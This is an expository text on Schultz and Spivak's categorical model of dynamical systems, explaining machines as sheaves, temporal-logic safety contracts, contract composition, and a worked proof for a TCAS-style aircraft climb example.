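An integrator takes a continuous curve x as input and outputs a curve s whose rate of change is x. Its input map is total and deterministic, because a continuous curve has exactly one integral from each starting value. But the integrator isn't inertial, because its output over the next second depends on its input during that second. If we feed s back through a function f, so that x = f(s), the loop obeys the differential equation s′ = f(s). With a one-second delay in the loop, the equation becomes s′(t) = f(s(t − 1)). The table compares the two loops for three choices of f, where s in the delayed loops stays at its starting value for the second before time 0.

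| Feedback | Start | Loop without a delay | Loop with a one-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(s) = −s | 1 | One future, which decays smoothly toward 0 | One future, which swings above and below 0 and dies away |
| f(s) = s² | 1 | s = 1/(1 − t), which has no continuation to t = 1 | One future, which reaches 2, 4.3 and 13.3 after one, two and three seconds and never ends |
| f(s) = 2√\|s\| | 0 | Many futures: s can stay at 0 for any length of time and then start to grow | One future, which stays at 0 |

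The first loop is total and deterministic without any delay, although neither component is inertial. The closure results don't cover such loops, so an engineer has to analyze each one separately, usually with the theory of differential equations.

The table also shows that a delay can change what a system does. In the loop with f(s) = −s, a one-second delay only adds some swings, but a two-second delay usually makes the swings keep growing. The loop is still total and deterministic, though a thermostat designer would reject it. These conditions therefore don't ensure that a system's one future is acceptable, which is a question for contracts. Adding a delay to a model is harmless only if the real system has a similar delay, or if the delay is too short to affect the behavior that matters.

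### Turning familiar systems into machines

Most engineers start from a standard model of a component, such as an automaton or a differential equation. Schultz and colleagues show how to turn two broad classes of these models into machines, and they check which conditions the resulting machines satisfy.

A discrete dynamical system has a set of states and two functions. The update function maps the present state and input to the next state, and the readout function maps the present state to the present output. If the system has finitely many states and a chosen starting state, computer scientists call it a Moore machine. A section of length n is a list of n + 1 pairs of an input and a state, in which each state after the first is the result of applying the update function to the previous pair.

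For the furnace controller, the input at each tick could be whether the room needs heat. This input decides which edge of its graph the controller follows:

| Present state | Next state if the room needs heat | Next state if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| off | igniting | off |
| igniting | burning | burning |
| burning | burning | off |

The controller outputs whether there is a flame, which there is only in the state "burning". If the controller is igniting now, there will be a flame at the next tick, whatever the next input is. In every discrete dynamical system, the present state and input fix the next state, which fixes the next output, so the machine is inertial by one tick. The update function also gives exactly one next state for each state and input, so the machine is total and deterministic.

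A continuous dynamical system, such as the room, has a differential equation in place of the update function, and its output is again a function of the state. The resulting machines are not always total and deterministic. Schultz and colleagues give two examples, s′ = s² and s′ = 2√|s|, which are the equations of the second and third undelayed loops above. The square root example doesn't fit their definition, which requires smooth functions, because 2√|s| has a sharp point at 0. If the function is smooth, two solutions that start together can never separate. The input map is therefore always deterministic for systems that fit the definition, and the remaining problems are missing continuations and a lack of inertia.

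The room is not inertial, because its temperature over the next second depends on the heat that arrives during that second. But its input map can still be total and deterministic. If the room loses heat in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, for instance, its equation has exactly one solution for each starting temperature and heat curve. A delay in the temperature sensor is then enough to make the room and sensor together inertial.

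Schultz and colleagues also translate continuous systems approximately into discrete ones using Euler's method, which replaces the curve with small straight steps. The next state is s + ε·f(s), where ε is the length of the step. This translation is compatible with wiring, so approximating the components and then connecting them gives the same result as connecting them first and then approximating. But the discrete system is always total, even if the original isn't. For s′ = s² with steps of 0.1, Euler's method goes from 1 at time 0 to about 6.1 at time 1 and about 9.9 at the next step. The true solution goes to infinity at time 1. A simulation that runs without errors is therefore no evidence that the continuous model has a continuation.

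To connect discrete and continuous machines to each other, we translate both into synchronous machines, which keep track of the phase of a common clock. Every discrete or continuous machine can be translated this way, and here too the order of wiring and translating doesn't matter. A machine that is total, deterministic or inertial remains so after translation.

Schultz and colleagues derive this from a general theorem about translations between kinds of machine. Apart from some technical requirements, the theorem mainly requires a translation to be compatible with extending behaviors in time. For the discrete case, they check that extending a behavior by one tick and then translating it gives the same result as translating it and then extending it by the time between two ticks. A digital controller that is inertial by one tick therefore becomes a synchronous machine whose output is fixed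 one tick ahead, or ten seconds ahead if the clock ticks every ten seconds.

### One clock and no probabilities

The composition formula uses the same length ℓ for every component, so it relies on the common time frame. We can still model a clock that runs slightly fast by making its reading part of a component's state and having that reading gain a second every day relative to the common time. For components with no common time, Schultz and colleagues suggest formalisms such as event structures, which record which events must come before others.

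A machine also has no probabilities. If a sensor occasionally fails, its state sheaf contains histories with and without failures, but no information about how common failures are. NextGen's target error rate therefore can't be expressed directly. Schultz and colleagues hoped to add random processes later, and Zardini and colleagues still listed uncertainty as future work in 2020.

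## Why can two compliant stretches of behavior join into a violation?

A machine's behaviors glue whenever its states match, but the behaviors an engineer would accept often don't. Schultz and Spivak illustrate this with signals they call "roughly monotonic". Such a signal f may dip for a moment, but no sample can be lower than one from 5 or more seconds earlier:

if t₁ + 5 ≤ t₂, then f(t₁) ≤ f(t₂).

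Every signal shorter than 5 seconds complies, because it doesn't contain two samples that far apart. The signal f(t) = 6 − t falls steadily from 6 to 0 over six seconds. Its stretches from time 0 to 4 and from time 2 to 6 both comply, and they agree from 2 to 4, so they join into a single signal. But f(0.5) is 5.5 and f(5.5) is 0.5, so the joined signal breaks the rule. We can cut any signal into compliant pieces this way, so if compliant pieces always joined into a compliant whole, every signal would comply.

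Schultz and Spivak note that two compliant stretches do join safely if their overlap is long enough. Ten seconds is enough, because the middle of the overlap is then at least 5 seconds after any sample before the overlap and at least 5 seconds before any sample after it. The first stretch rules out a fall from the earlier sample to the middle, and the second rules out a fall from the middle to the later sample.

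No length of overlap guarantees compliance in their other example, signals of "bounded difference", like the earlier recordings in which the temperature varies by at most 5 degrees. If the temperature rises by 0.01 degrees per second, it rises by 5 degrees over 500 seconds, which the rule allows. Two such stretches that overlap for 499 seconds join into one of 501 seconds, over which the temperature rises by 5.01 degrees. If we require a longer overlap, a slower rise can still produce a violation. Short stretches don't comply automatically here, since a signal can break the rule at once by jumping 6 degrees.

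### Contracts that survive clipping

Schultz and colleagues encountered this problem in 2016, when they attached contracts to machines. Their example is a discrete machine that must output a False within 5 seconds of receiving two Trues in a row. A stretch of length 6 has ticks numbered 0 to 6. If the inputs at ticks 0 and 1 are both True, then at least one output from tick 2 to tick 6 must be False. A longer stretch is valid if every piece of length 6 is. Their contracts count any shorter stretch as valid, because the False could still come after it ends.

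A safety contract on an input sheaf A and an output sheaf B is a sub-presheaf of A × B. For every length, it picks out the valid pairs of an input and an output signal. Any clip of a valid pair must be valid, but gluing valid pairs together need not produce a valid pair. In the example, every pair of length 4 is valid, but some pairs of length 8 are not. If the contract had to be a sheaf, it could not take history into account. Discrete signals glue together from stretches of a single tick, and every such stretch is valid in the example, so every longer pair would have to be valid too.

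A machine satisfies a contract if every section of its state sheaf produces a valid pair. The state sheaf still glues, which is consistent with the contract's failure to glue because a state can contain memory that doesn't show on the ports. Suppose the machine counts the ticks since it last received two Trues. One history ends with a count of 4 and another starts with a count of 0. Even if both have the same port values at that moment, the machine can't follow the first history with the second because their states differ.

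Contracts combine along a wiring diagram much as machines do. A pair of outside signals is valid for the whole system if some choice of signals on the inner wires satisfies every component's contract at once. For example, consider two components connected in series, where the first must output a True within 5 ticks of receiving one, and the second must do so within 3. A single True comes in at tick 0, and no True comes out. After 7 ticks this is still valid, because the first component could have waited until tick 5, which gives the second until tick 8. After 8 ticks, no signal on the inner wire satisfies both contracts. The combined contract is therefore a deadline of 8 ticks, which is not stated in either component's contract.

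Schultz and colleagues prove that if each machine satisfies its contract, the composite machine satisfies the combined contract. This is because a state of the composite includes the actual signals on the inner wires, and those signals satisfy all the contracts. An engineer can therefore work out what the whole system guarantees from the contracts alone, without knowing the components' states.

### A timeline whose points are intervals

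This remedy leaves behaviors and contracts in different settings, because behavior types are sheaves and contracts are only presheaves. The logic of the sheaf topos can't express a contract like the one above, since in that logic anything true on both halves of an interval is true on the whole. In their book, Schultz and Spivak bring behaviors and contracts into one setting by changing the timeline.

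On the real line, the windows (0, 4) and (2, 6) cover (0, 6), because every moment between 0 and 6 lies in at least one of them. Schultz and Spivak replace the real line with the interval domain, whose points are closed intervals [d, u] with d ≤ u. An ordinary moment t becomes the interval [t, t], and the window (r, s) becomes the set of all closed intervals [d, u] with r < d and u < s. The point [1, 5] belongs to (0, 6), but it isn't in (0, 4), because 5 is greater than 4, or in (2, 6), because 1 is less than 2. The two windows no longer cover (0, 6), so a property that holds on both may fail on (0, 6). The interval [0.5, 5.5], on which the falling signal violates its rule, is also outside both windows.

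We can draw this by plotting each closed interval above its midpoint, at a height of half its length. The window (0, 6) becomes a triangle with its base on the timeline and its peak at height 3. The windows (0, 4) and (2, 6) become triangles of height 2, and the valley between their peaks has its lowest point at height 1, above time 3. The interval [1, 5] is plotted at height 2 above time 3, so it is inside the large triangle but outside both small ones.

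The interval domain still requires one kind of gluing, in which a window is covered by all the smaller windows strictly inside it, such as (0.1, 5.9) and (0.01, 5.99) inside (0, 6). Roughly monotonic signals satisfy this condition because a violation involves two particular times, and any two times in a window also lie in a slightly smaller window, where the violation would already appear. Signals of bounded difference satisfy it for the same reason, so both are sheaves on the interval domain. Matching continuous curves still join, but the definition no longer requires this of every behavior type.

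### Lengths without dates

The interval domain still has an origin, so every window has a date. Spivak and Schultz (2019), in *A topos-theoretic approach to systems and behavior*, point out that sheaves on a dated timeline provide no relationship between the behaviors possible over (0, 3) and those possible over (2, 5). This makes delays awkward to describe, since a delay involves the same behavior occurring in two windows. It also conflicts with the usual scientific assumption that an experiment that works today will work tomorrow, all else being equal.

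Schultz and Spivak therefore treat all intervals of the same length as one object. The lengths and placements are the same as in Int, but the coverings are different. Each length ℓ has only one covering, which consists of all the placements that trim something from both ends, whereas the coverings in Int cut an interval at a single instant. The sheaves for this new covering form the topos B and are the book's behavior types.

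Some behaviors, such as holidays, depend on the date. For these, B contains a behavior type called Time, whose sections are the possible behaviors of a perfect clock. A section of length ℓ is a pair (d, u) with u − d = ℓ, where d is the clock's reading at the start and u is its reading at the end. Over 3 seconds, the clock might go from 0 to 3 or from 2 to 5. Trimming 1 second from the left and half a second from the right of the first section gives a section that goes from 1 to 2.5. A formula that depends on the date has to mention a clock explicitly.

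Schultz and Spivak prove that a sheaf on the dated interval domain is the same thing as a behavior type in B with a map to Time. The map gives each section a clock reading, much as the map to Sync gave each section of a synchronous sheaf a phase. Their book uses four toposes in all:

| | Matching behaviors always join | Matching behaviors may fail to join |
|---|---|---|
| Every interval has a date | Sheaves on the real line | Sheaves on the interval domain |
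| Only lengths matter | B_π | B |

Each topos on the left sits inside the one to its right, and moving from the top row to the bottom row removes the dates. The π stands for "pointwise", because we can check every property in the left column by looking near individual moments. π also names a modality, an operator that turns a proposition into its pointwise version. The pointwise version of "roughly monotonic" is true of every signal, since no signal can break the rule at a single moment.

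### Truth as a collection of intervals

Spivak and Schultz explain that in B we ask over what intervals a signal is roughly monotonic, rather than whether it is. For the signal that falls from 6 to 0, the answer is all the intervals shorter than 5 seconds. Fong, Speranzon and Spivak (2019) describe such answers without topos theory in *Temporal Landscapes*. A truth value is a collection of closed intervals. If it contains an interval, it also contains every subinterval and some interval that extends slightly further on both sides. They call it a temporal landscape because its outline looks like a mountain range when plotted.

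One example in the paper is a forecast of rain between 2:00 and 17:00, but never for more than three hours at a time. The landscape contains the interval from 3:55 to 6:12, because it could rain throughout that time. It doesn't contain the interval from 2:06 to 7:20, because the rain has to stop at some point in those five hours. A list of the moments when it might rain couldn't express this limit, since it would include every moment between 2:00 and 17:00.

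In another example, two blinks of an emergency light in a room signal danger. Agent A is in the room from time 0 to 3 and agent B from 2 to 4, so at least one of them is there at every moment from 0 to 4. But if the light blinks at 1.5 and again at 3.5, A sees only the first blink and B only the second. Unless they talk to each other, both miss the alarm.

The logic can express both facts. "A is in the room or B is in the room" holds on an interval only if the same agent is there throughout, so it fails on [1.5, 3.5]. Its double negation does hold there, because there is no part of the interval on which both agents are absent. In classical logic a statement and its double negation are equivalent, so distinguishing the two facts would require other formulas.

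Because truth passes to subintervals, Schultz and Spivak interpret it as a lack of refutation. A property is true on an interval if it is not false on any subinterval, so it counts as true on any interval too short to contain a refutation. Computer scientists call such a property a safety property. A one-hour test therefore can't reveal a violation that takes a day to occur.

A machine can also satisfy a contract of this kind by getting stuck. Suppose the contract requires the machine to do b within 10 seconds of a, but none of the machine's histories continues for more than 8 seconds after a. No history is long enough to violate the contract, so the machine satisfies it without ever doing b. An engineer who relies on such a contract therefore needs to know that the machine is total.

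### "Within 10 seconds" and "eventually"

In a recording over the window (0, 20), a occurs at 3 seconds and b never occurs. The property "b follows a within 10 seconds" fails on every interval that includes both 3 and 13, because such an interval contains a and the next 10 seconds without b. It holds on every other interval, each of which lies inside (0, 13) or (3, 20). The property therefore holds on both of those stretches but fails on the whole recording.

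If the deadline is longer than 10 seconds, we need a longer recording to find a violation. If we require only that b eventually follows a, no recording is long enough, because the missing b could always come after the recording ends. The promise is then true on every finite recording, even for a machine that never does b. Requiring b to follow a within some unspecified deadline doesn't help, because there is always a deadline longer than the recording.

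The same thing happens in a formula from Spivak and Schultz's talk. Whenever a moving object touches blue, the formula requires it to spend one full second on blue, starting r seconds after the touch for some r between 0 and 5. A claim about that second counts as true on any window that doesn't contain the whole second. Since r could be 5, we can't refute the formula until the window reaches 6 seconds past the touch. If we delete the upper limit on r, we can always choose a second that starts after the window ends, so the formula becomes true on every finite window.

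A stricter reading doesn't work either. We can't make "b happens" true only on windows that contain an occurrence of b, because a statement true on a window must also be true on all its subintervals, and some of those don't contain b. Rephrasing it as "it is not the case that b never happens", which means the same thing in classical logic, doesn't help. In B, a negation holds on an interval only if the negated statement fails on every subinterval. If b is an instantaneous event, every interval of positive length has subintervals on which b doesn't happen. This version of "eventually" is therefore always false, even on a window in which b happens, whereas the looser reading is always true.

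Schultz and Spivak acknowledge that every property they can discuss is a safety property, and that all their logical operations turn safety properties into safety properties. They also translate classical temporal logic, which includes "eventually", into their own. This is consistent because the translation requires each basic statement to be decidable, meaning that at every time either the statement or its negation holds. An "or" in B holds on a window only if one side holds throughout. A decidable statement about 25 seconds past the hour is therefore either true throughout the window or false throughout it, whether or not the window reaches that time.

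The translation thus treats facts about all times, including future ones, as already settled, and "eventually" keeps its usual meaning. Fong and colleagues describe this as a kind of omniscience about the future in standard temporal logic. Temporal type theory avoids it by attaching what happens over an interval to the interval itself. Statements read off a recording are not settled in advance. "The light is on at 25 seconds" counts as true on a window that ends at 20 seconds, because nothing in that window refutes it, but it may turn out to be false on a window that ends at 30 seconds.

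Part of a promise with no time limit can still be checked. Suppose a furnace has to stay on until the room reaches 19 degrees. In classical temporal logic, this "until" requires that the room reach 19 degrees at some point and that the furnace stay on up to then. If we judge the promise on recordings, only the second requirement remains. A recording in which the furnace turns off at 18 degrees violates it, but one in which the furnace runs forever in a cold room does not. To rule out that second case, the engineer has to add a time limit, as in metric temporal logic, which Schultz and Spivak also translate. If the room must reach 19 degrees within 5 minutes, a recording slightly longer than 5 minutes is enough to catch a failure.

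## How do component contracts yield a guarantee for the whole system?

In the topos B, contracts are propositions, so an engineer can combine them with ordinary logic. Schultz and Spivak give a single rule, in which connected ports share a variable and the system has a guarantee if the component contracts together imply it.

### One variable per wire

A component's context is a list of variables, one for each port, each with that port's behavior type. The component's contract φ is a proposition about these variables. Once we know that a machine satisfies φ, we can work with φ alone.

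To connect components, we give all the ports on a wire the same variable. Variables on ports that stay open to the outside are exposed, and the others are hidden. An outer contract φ′ is a proposition about the exposed variables, and the system satisfies it if we can prove

for all hidden signals: (φ₁ and φ₂ and … and φₙ) ⇒ φ′.

In the thermostat example, we could expose the temperature and hide the on-off signal and the heat from the furnace. The earlier argument for the 18.4°C limit is the kind of proof required, because it works for every signal and heat curve consistent with the three promises.

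The rule doesn't distinguish inputs from outputs. In *A higher-order temporal logic for dynamical systems*, Spivak, Schultz and Vasilakopoulou treat each component as a constraint on its variables, as Willems did.

Spivak (2017), in *Compositional contracts for hybrid dynamical systems*, gives an example with four machines from four suppliers, none of whom knows anything about the others' products. The contracts are φ₁(t, u, v), φ₂(v, w, x), φ₃(u, w, x, y) and φ₄(x, z), and the exposed variables are t, v and z. To establish an outer contract φ′(t, v, z), we have to show that the four contracts imply it for all u, w, x and y. The variable v connects the first two machines but is also exposed, so we don't quantify over it. (The book's formula for the same example does, which is a slip.)

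### The strongest outer contract

The rule checks a guarantee that the engineer has already thought of. Schultz and Spivak also write down the strongest guarantee that the contracts support:

Φ′ = there exist hidden signals such that φ₁ and φ₂ and … and φₙ.

The contract Φ′ has the same form as the combined contract that gave the 8-tick deadline earlier, and the system satisfies it for the same reason. Φ′ implies every other outer contract φ′ that the system satisfies. If Φ′ holds, we can choose hidden signals that meet all the component contracts, so φ′ follows from the rule.

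"There exist" has a slightly unusual meaning in B. It holds on a window if suitable signals exist on every smaller window strictly inside it, even if none exist on the whole window. Suppose the exposed signal is x(t) = 1/t on the window from 0 to 1, and the hidden signal is a constant c that must be at least x throughout. No constant is large enough for the whole window, because 1/t grows without limit near 0. But every smaller window strictly inside it starts at some time a > 0, and c = 1/a is large enough there. For example, c = 100 works on a window that starts at 0.01. Φ′ therefore holds on the whole window.

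Other contract theories use the same idea. In *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), a contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee. A component has to meet the guarantee whenever the assumption holds, so we can rewrite the pair as one "if … then …" proposition. The guarantee of the composite contract is the conjunction of these propositions, and the composite contract is the strongest one that a system satisfies when each component meets its own. Schultz and Spivak's version also hides the inner wires.

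### An airplane that has to climb

The case study in Schultz and Spivak's book is what they call a toy example, based on the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells an airliner's pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The example has one airplane that has to reach a safe altitude, instead of two that have to stay apart. We can think of this altitude as the difference between two airplanes' altitudes.

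TCAS measures the altitude, commanding "climb" below a threshold and "level" above it. The pilot passes each command to the airplane after a fixed delay. The airplane responds instantly, either flying level or climbing at a fixed rate.

The altitude a is a continuous curve, and ȧ is its rate of change. TCAS's command T and the pilot's command P are timed walks between "level" and "climb". The constants safe, margin, delay and rate are positive, and the threshold is safe + margin.

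| Contract | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | The margin is positive, and the altitude is never negative. | margin > 0 ∧ a ≥ 0 |
| θ₂ (TCAS) | Above the threshold the command is "level", and below it the command is "climb". | (a > safe + margin ⇒ T = level) ∧ (a < safe + margin ⇒ T = climb) |
| θ₃ (airplane) | On "level" the altitude stays constant, and on "climb" it rises at the fixed rate. | (P = level ⇒ ȧ = 0) ∧ (P = climb ⇒ ȧ = rate) |
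| θ₄ (pilot) | The pilot's command is TCAS's command, shifted later by the delay. | For all times d < u and both commands v: ↓[d, u+delay] ↑[d, u] (T = v) ⇔ ↓[d, u+delay] ↑[d+delay, u+delay] (P = v) |

The arrows in θ₄ are modalities. ↑[d, u] restricts a proposition to the times between d and u, and ↓[d, u] makes it count as true on any window that doesn't contain all of [d, u]. So θ₄ compares TCAS's command with the pilot's delayed copy only on windows long enough to contain both.

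When the pilot switches from "level" to "climb", the altitude curve has a corner, so it has no ordinary derivative there. Schultz and Spivak's derivative can have an interval as its value, and at this corner it is the interval from 0 to rate. This doesn't conflict with θ₃, because at the moment of the switch P is neither "level" nor "climb".

T and P are hidden, and the altitude is exposed. The outer contract is that if a window contains time 0, then at all times t in it after M = delay + safe/rate, the altitude is safe:

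∀(t : Time). ↓₀ (t > M ⇒ a ≥ safe),

where ↓₀ is short for ↓[0, 0].

### The proof

Schultz and Spivak first prove the lemma that the altitude never decreases. This does not follow immediately from θ₃, because "P = level or P = climb" fails on any window that contains a switch. On windows where that statement holds, θ₃ makes ȧ either 0 or rate, so the altitude cannot decrease.

Its double negation holds, because a timed walk has only finitely many jumps, so every window contains a smaller one without a jump, on which P is one of the two commands. This gives the double negation of ȧ ≥ 0. But ȧ ≥ 0 is itself a negation, "not ȧ < 0", and three negations reduce to one even in constructive logic. So ȧ ≥ 0 holds, and the altitude never decreases.

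For the main proof, let N = safe/rate, which is how long the airplane takes to climb from 0 to the safe altitude. At time N, either the altitude is above safe or it is below safe + margin. In the first case it stays above safe by the lemma, and we are done, because M is later than N. The second case takes five steps:

1. By the lemma, the altitude is below safe + margin at every time from 0 to N.
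2. By θ₂, TCAS therefore commands "climb" throughout that time.
3. By θ₄, the pilot commands "climb" from time delay to time N + delay, which is M.
4. By θ₃, the airplane climbs at the fixed rate for N seconds, so it gains rate × N = safe.
5. By θ₁, its altitude at time delay was at least 0. At time M it is therefore at least safe, and by the lemma it remains so.

The two cases at time N overlap because the proof is constructive. If they met at a single value and the altitude were extremely close to it, we might have no approximation good enough to tell which case holds. With the overlap, a good enough approximation always establishes either "above safe" or "below safe + margin". This is the only step that needs a positive margin. A classical proof could divide the cases at a single value, so it would work with a margin of zero.

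The proof also has to split into cases at a single moment, because "or" can fail over a window. If the altitude rises from below safe to above safe + margin during the window, neither alternative holds throughout it.

### A 45-second flight

Let the safe altitude be 1,000 feet, the margin 100 feet, the climb rate 25 feet per second and the delay 5 seconds. Then N is 40 seconds and M is 45 seconds. The rate and delay are realistic. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), by the airline association IATA and the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, gives 5 seconds as the time within which pilots should respond to a first advisory, and 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) as the climb rate it normally requires.

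Suppose the airplane starts at altitude 0 with the pilot flying level:

| Time (seconds) | TCAS command | Pilot's command | Altitude (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | climb | level | 0 |
| 5 to 45 | climb | climb | rises from 0 to 1,000 |
| 45 to 49 | climb | climb | rises from 1,000 to 1,100 |
| 49 to 54 | level | climb | rises from 1,100 to 1,225 |
| after 54 | level | level | 1,225 |

At 44.9 seconds the altitude is 997.5 feet, so no bound shorter than 45 seconds would hold for every flight. (Strictly, a window that contains time 0 has to begin slightly before it, so the flight can take as close to 45 seconds as we like.) θ₄ also allows the pilot to be climbing already at time 0, because it doesn't restrict what the pilot does before the first command has had time to arrive. In that case the airplane reaches 1,000 feet after 40 seconds.

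The condition that the window contains time 0 is necessary. Suppose a recording starts at second 40 with the airplane at 200 feet, and the pilot flies level for the first 5 seconds. At second 46 the altitude is 225 feet. This recording satisfies all four contracts, because it doesn't show which commands TCAS gave before second 40.

The strongest outer contract implies more than this guarantee, for example that an airplane starting below 1,100 feet never goes above 1,225. The proof of safety never uses the first half of θ₂, the part about "level", so it would also apply to a TCAS that always commands "climb" and sends the airplane up forever. An engineer who cares about the upper limit has to include it in the outer contract.

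### Contracts that can't all hold

If the component contracts contradict each other, the composition rule lets them imply every outer contract, including absurd ones, because a contradiction implies any statement. This is a weakness of the rule.

Suppose another supplier adds a fifth contract, promising that the altitude never exceeds 900 feet. The flight in the table takes 41 seconds to reach 900 feet, and no flight can take longer, so the five contracts together allow no flight longer than 41 seconds. We can still prove that the airplane is above 1,000 feet after 45 seconds, but because no flight lasts that long, we can also prove that it is below 0 feet by then. A 30-second test would not reveal the conflict, because the contracts are compatible over short windows.

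Some contradictions are harder to see. If the pilot responds instantly and θ₂ is changed so that TCAS commands "climb" at exactly 1,100 feet as well as below it, an airplane that starts on the ground has no way to continue once it reaches 1,100 feet. If it stayed at that altitude, the command would be "climb", so it would have to rise. If it rose, the command would have been "level" the whole time it was above 1,100 feet, so it couldn't have risen.

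The original θ₂ avoids this by not specifying the command at exactly 1,100 feet. A 5-second delay also avoids it, because the airplane keeps climbing for 5 seconds after it passes the threshold.

Real components always do something when we connect them. If the contracts allow no behavior, at least one of them must be false of its component. An engineer therefore has to show separately that the components can run together. The simplest way is to give one behavior that satisfies all the contracts for any length of time. The flight in the table is such a behavior for θ₁ to θ₄, since it can stay at 1,225 feet forever. Schultz and Spivak's proof doesn't include this step.

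Even if one flight goes well, another could get stuck. To rule this out, we need the composite machine to be total, which the earlier results on wiring can provide. The loop contains a delay because the pilot is a delay box. But TCAS has no response to some inputs, because a continuous altitude curve can cross 1,100 feet infinitely often within a second, and a timed walk can't have infinitely many jumps in that time. We can avoid this by allowing only curves that never decrease on the altitude port. By the lemma, this restriction rules out no flights here.

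### Sensor errors and human pilots

TCAS in the toy model reacts to the true altitude, but a real altimeter has errors, which the margin can absorb. Suppose the reading can be wrong by up to 60 feet. TCAS then commands "climb" whenever the true altitude is below 1,040 feet, since the reading is below 1,100. The proof needs only this half of θ₂, so it still works with a margin of 40 feet and gives the same bound of 45 seconds.

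The guarantee fails if the error can exceed the margin. For example, if the reading is 150 feet too high, an airplane flying level at 980 feet appears to be at 1,130 feet, so TCAS commands "level" and the airplane never reaches 1,000 feet.

θ₄ is stricter than it looks, because it requires a delay of exactly 5 seconds. A pilot who reacts in 3 seconds violates it. We can replace it with a weaker contract, in which any command that TCAS keeps giving takes effect within 5 seconds and stays in effect as long as TCAS keeps giving it.

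The proof then splits into cases at time M instead of N. If the altitude is below 1,100 feet at 45 seconds, TCAS has been commanding "climb" since time 0. The pilot has therefore been climbing since 5 seconds at the latest, so the airplane has gained at least 1,000 feet. Many more pilots satisfy the weaker contract, and it gives the same bound.

No real airplane satisfies the airplane's contract, because θ₃ requires the climb rate to jump from 0 to 25 feet per second. In its guidance, IATA expects the pilot to accelerate at a quarter of g, or about 8 feet per second squared. The airplane would take about 3 seconds to reach the full climb rate and end up 39 feet below the modeled altitude. It would reach 1,000 feet after about 46.6 seconds, so the 45-second guarantee would be wrong. An accurate contract could guarantee that the airplane gains at least 25s − 39 feet in s seconds of "climb"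 from level flight.

No such adjustment covers a pilot who disobeys. IATA lists several ways pilots deviate from the advisory. Some don't follow it at all, and in the toy model their airplane stays at altitude 0. Some respond too weakly, and an airplane climbing at 15 feet per second is at 600 feet after 45 seconds. Others move in the opposite direction, which the toy model can't represent because it has no "descend" command. An excessive response would reach the safe altitude early, but it can bring the airplane into conflict with a third aircraft.

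These cases matter because IATA calls the pilots' response the most important single factor in how well TCAS performs. EUROCONTROL studied how often pilots comply by analyzing 1,176 advisories that lasted more than 8 seconds, taken from a year of recordings in core European airspace. A contract like θ₄ can't express a compliance rate, because it either holds or fails for a given flight.

### A version with a periodic logic and three maneuvers

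Speranzon and colleagues model a collision avoidance system in more detail. Its logic has three states, "level flight", "climb" and "descend", and starts in "level flight". Every τ seconds it receives the altitudes and current maneuvers of both aircraft and chooses a state, which it outputs until the next update. The two aircraft exchange their data instantly and have synchronized clocks.

The pilot, who reacts without delay, sets the elevator, the control surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. The airplane is modeled by a linear differential equation with four variables: the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air), the pitch angle of the nose, its rate of change, and the altitude.

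IATA reports that TCAS reassesses an advisory every second. If TCAS in the toy model also updated once a second, its first command could come up to a second after time 0, so the bound would grow from 45 to 46 seconds.

Speranzon and colleagues use the composition formula to combine the machines themselves instead of their contracts. The result is a hybrid system whose discrete states determine how the airplane moves. They did not have to design it as a hybrid system or decide in advance which states would be discrete.

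They also write a contract for the airplane but don't prove that the whole system is safe. In this contract, "climb" increases the pitch angle at a fixed rate, "descend" decreases it at that rate, and "level" keeps it constant. The contract couldn't replace θ₃, because if the nose is 2 degrees above its level-flight position when the command changes to "level", it stays there. At 700 feet per second, the airplane would keep climbing at about 24 feet per second.

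Speranzon and colleagues conceded that for such a simple example the approach looked "overwhelmingly complicated, with little or no gain". They expected it to be useful in larger systems, where engineers can mix and match components, but they could not test this because they lacked the tools for more complicated scenarios. In 2018 no software could translate models into sheaves, although they thought much of the work was mechanical enough to automate. For the proofs, they suggested theorem provers such as Lean, which help a person write a proof and check each step.

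### The second airplane

The largest simplification in the toy model is that it has only one airplane. In his 2017 slides, Spivak proposes adding a second by replacing the altitude a with the difference |a₁ − a₂| and handling separately the cases where each airplane is higher. He doesn't expect this to be much harder.

However, the lemma would no longer hold, and the proof depends on it in both cases. A single airplane that only climbs or flies level can't lose altitude, but two airplanes can lose separation. If one has to cross the other's altitude, for example, the separation shrinks to zero before it grows. Even without a crossing, our airplane's contracts don't determine the separation. Suppose both airplanes start at the same altitude, and ours begins to climb at 25 feet per second after 5 seconds:

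| What the other airplane does after 5 seconds | Time until they are 1,000 feet apart |
|---|---|
| Descends at 25 feet per second | 25 seconds |
| Flies level | 45 seconds |
| Climbs at 25 feet per second | Never |

Real TCAS units coordinate over a data link to avoid the last row, so that if one advises a climb, the other advises a descent. This works only if both pilots comply. Lincoln Laboratory (2018) evaluated version 7.1 of the TCAS logic on more than eight million simulated encounters between pairs of aircraft, derived from actual tracks in US airspace. One main goal was to study encounters in which one pilot ignores the advisory. These simulations test the actual logic under conditions the toy model leaves out, but they only sample the possible encounters, whereas the proof covers every flight that satisfies its contracts.

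Airplanes also move in and out of contact, so the wiring changes. Spivak gives the two ports separate variables, s₁ and s₂, and adds a contract that equates them only under some condition. If two airplanes are in contact from time b to time c, the contract is b < t < c ⇒ s₁ = s₂. Outside that period, our airplane's TCAS receives no information about the other's intentions, and any guarantee of separation must depend on a promise about how the other airplane flies.

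## What if each component's guarantee depends on another's?

Two pilots may each promise to keep clear of the other's airplane as long as the other pilot also keeps clear. When promises depend on each other like this, we can't always conclude that both pilots will keep clear, even if neither breaks a promise. We can conclude this if each promise extends a little further into the future than the condition it depends on.

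### Promises with conditions

Engineers write conditional guarantees as assume-guarantee contracts, a main subject of *Contracts for System Design* by Benveniste, Damm and colleagues (2018). In temporal type theory, a contract with assumption A and guarantee G becomes the proposition A ⇒ G about the signals on the component's ports.

*Categorical Semantics of Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (Bakirtzis, Fleming and Vasilakopoulou, 2020) gives the example of a component that divides x by y. Its contract assumes that y is not 0 (A) and guarantees that the output is x/y (G). If the contract means "A implies G", then inputs of 3 and 0 with an output of 25 satisfy it, because A is false. The paper also considers reading the contract as "A and G", which the same values violate. But the component can't stop another part from sending it a zero, so it can ensure only the implication by itself.

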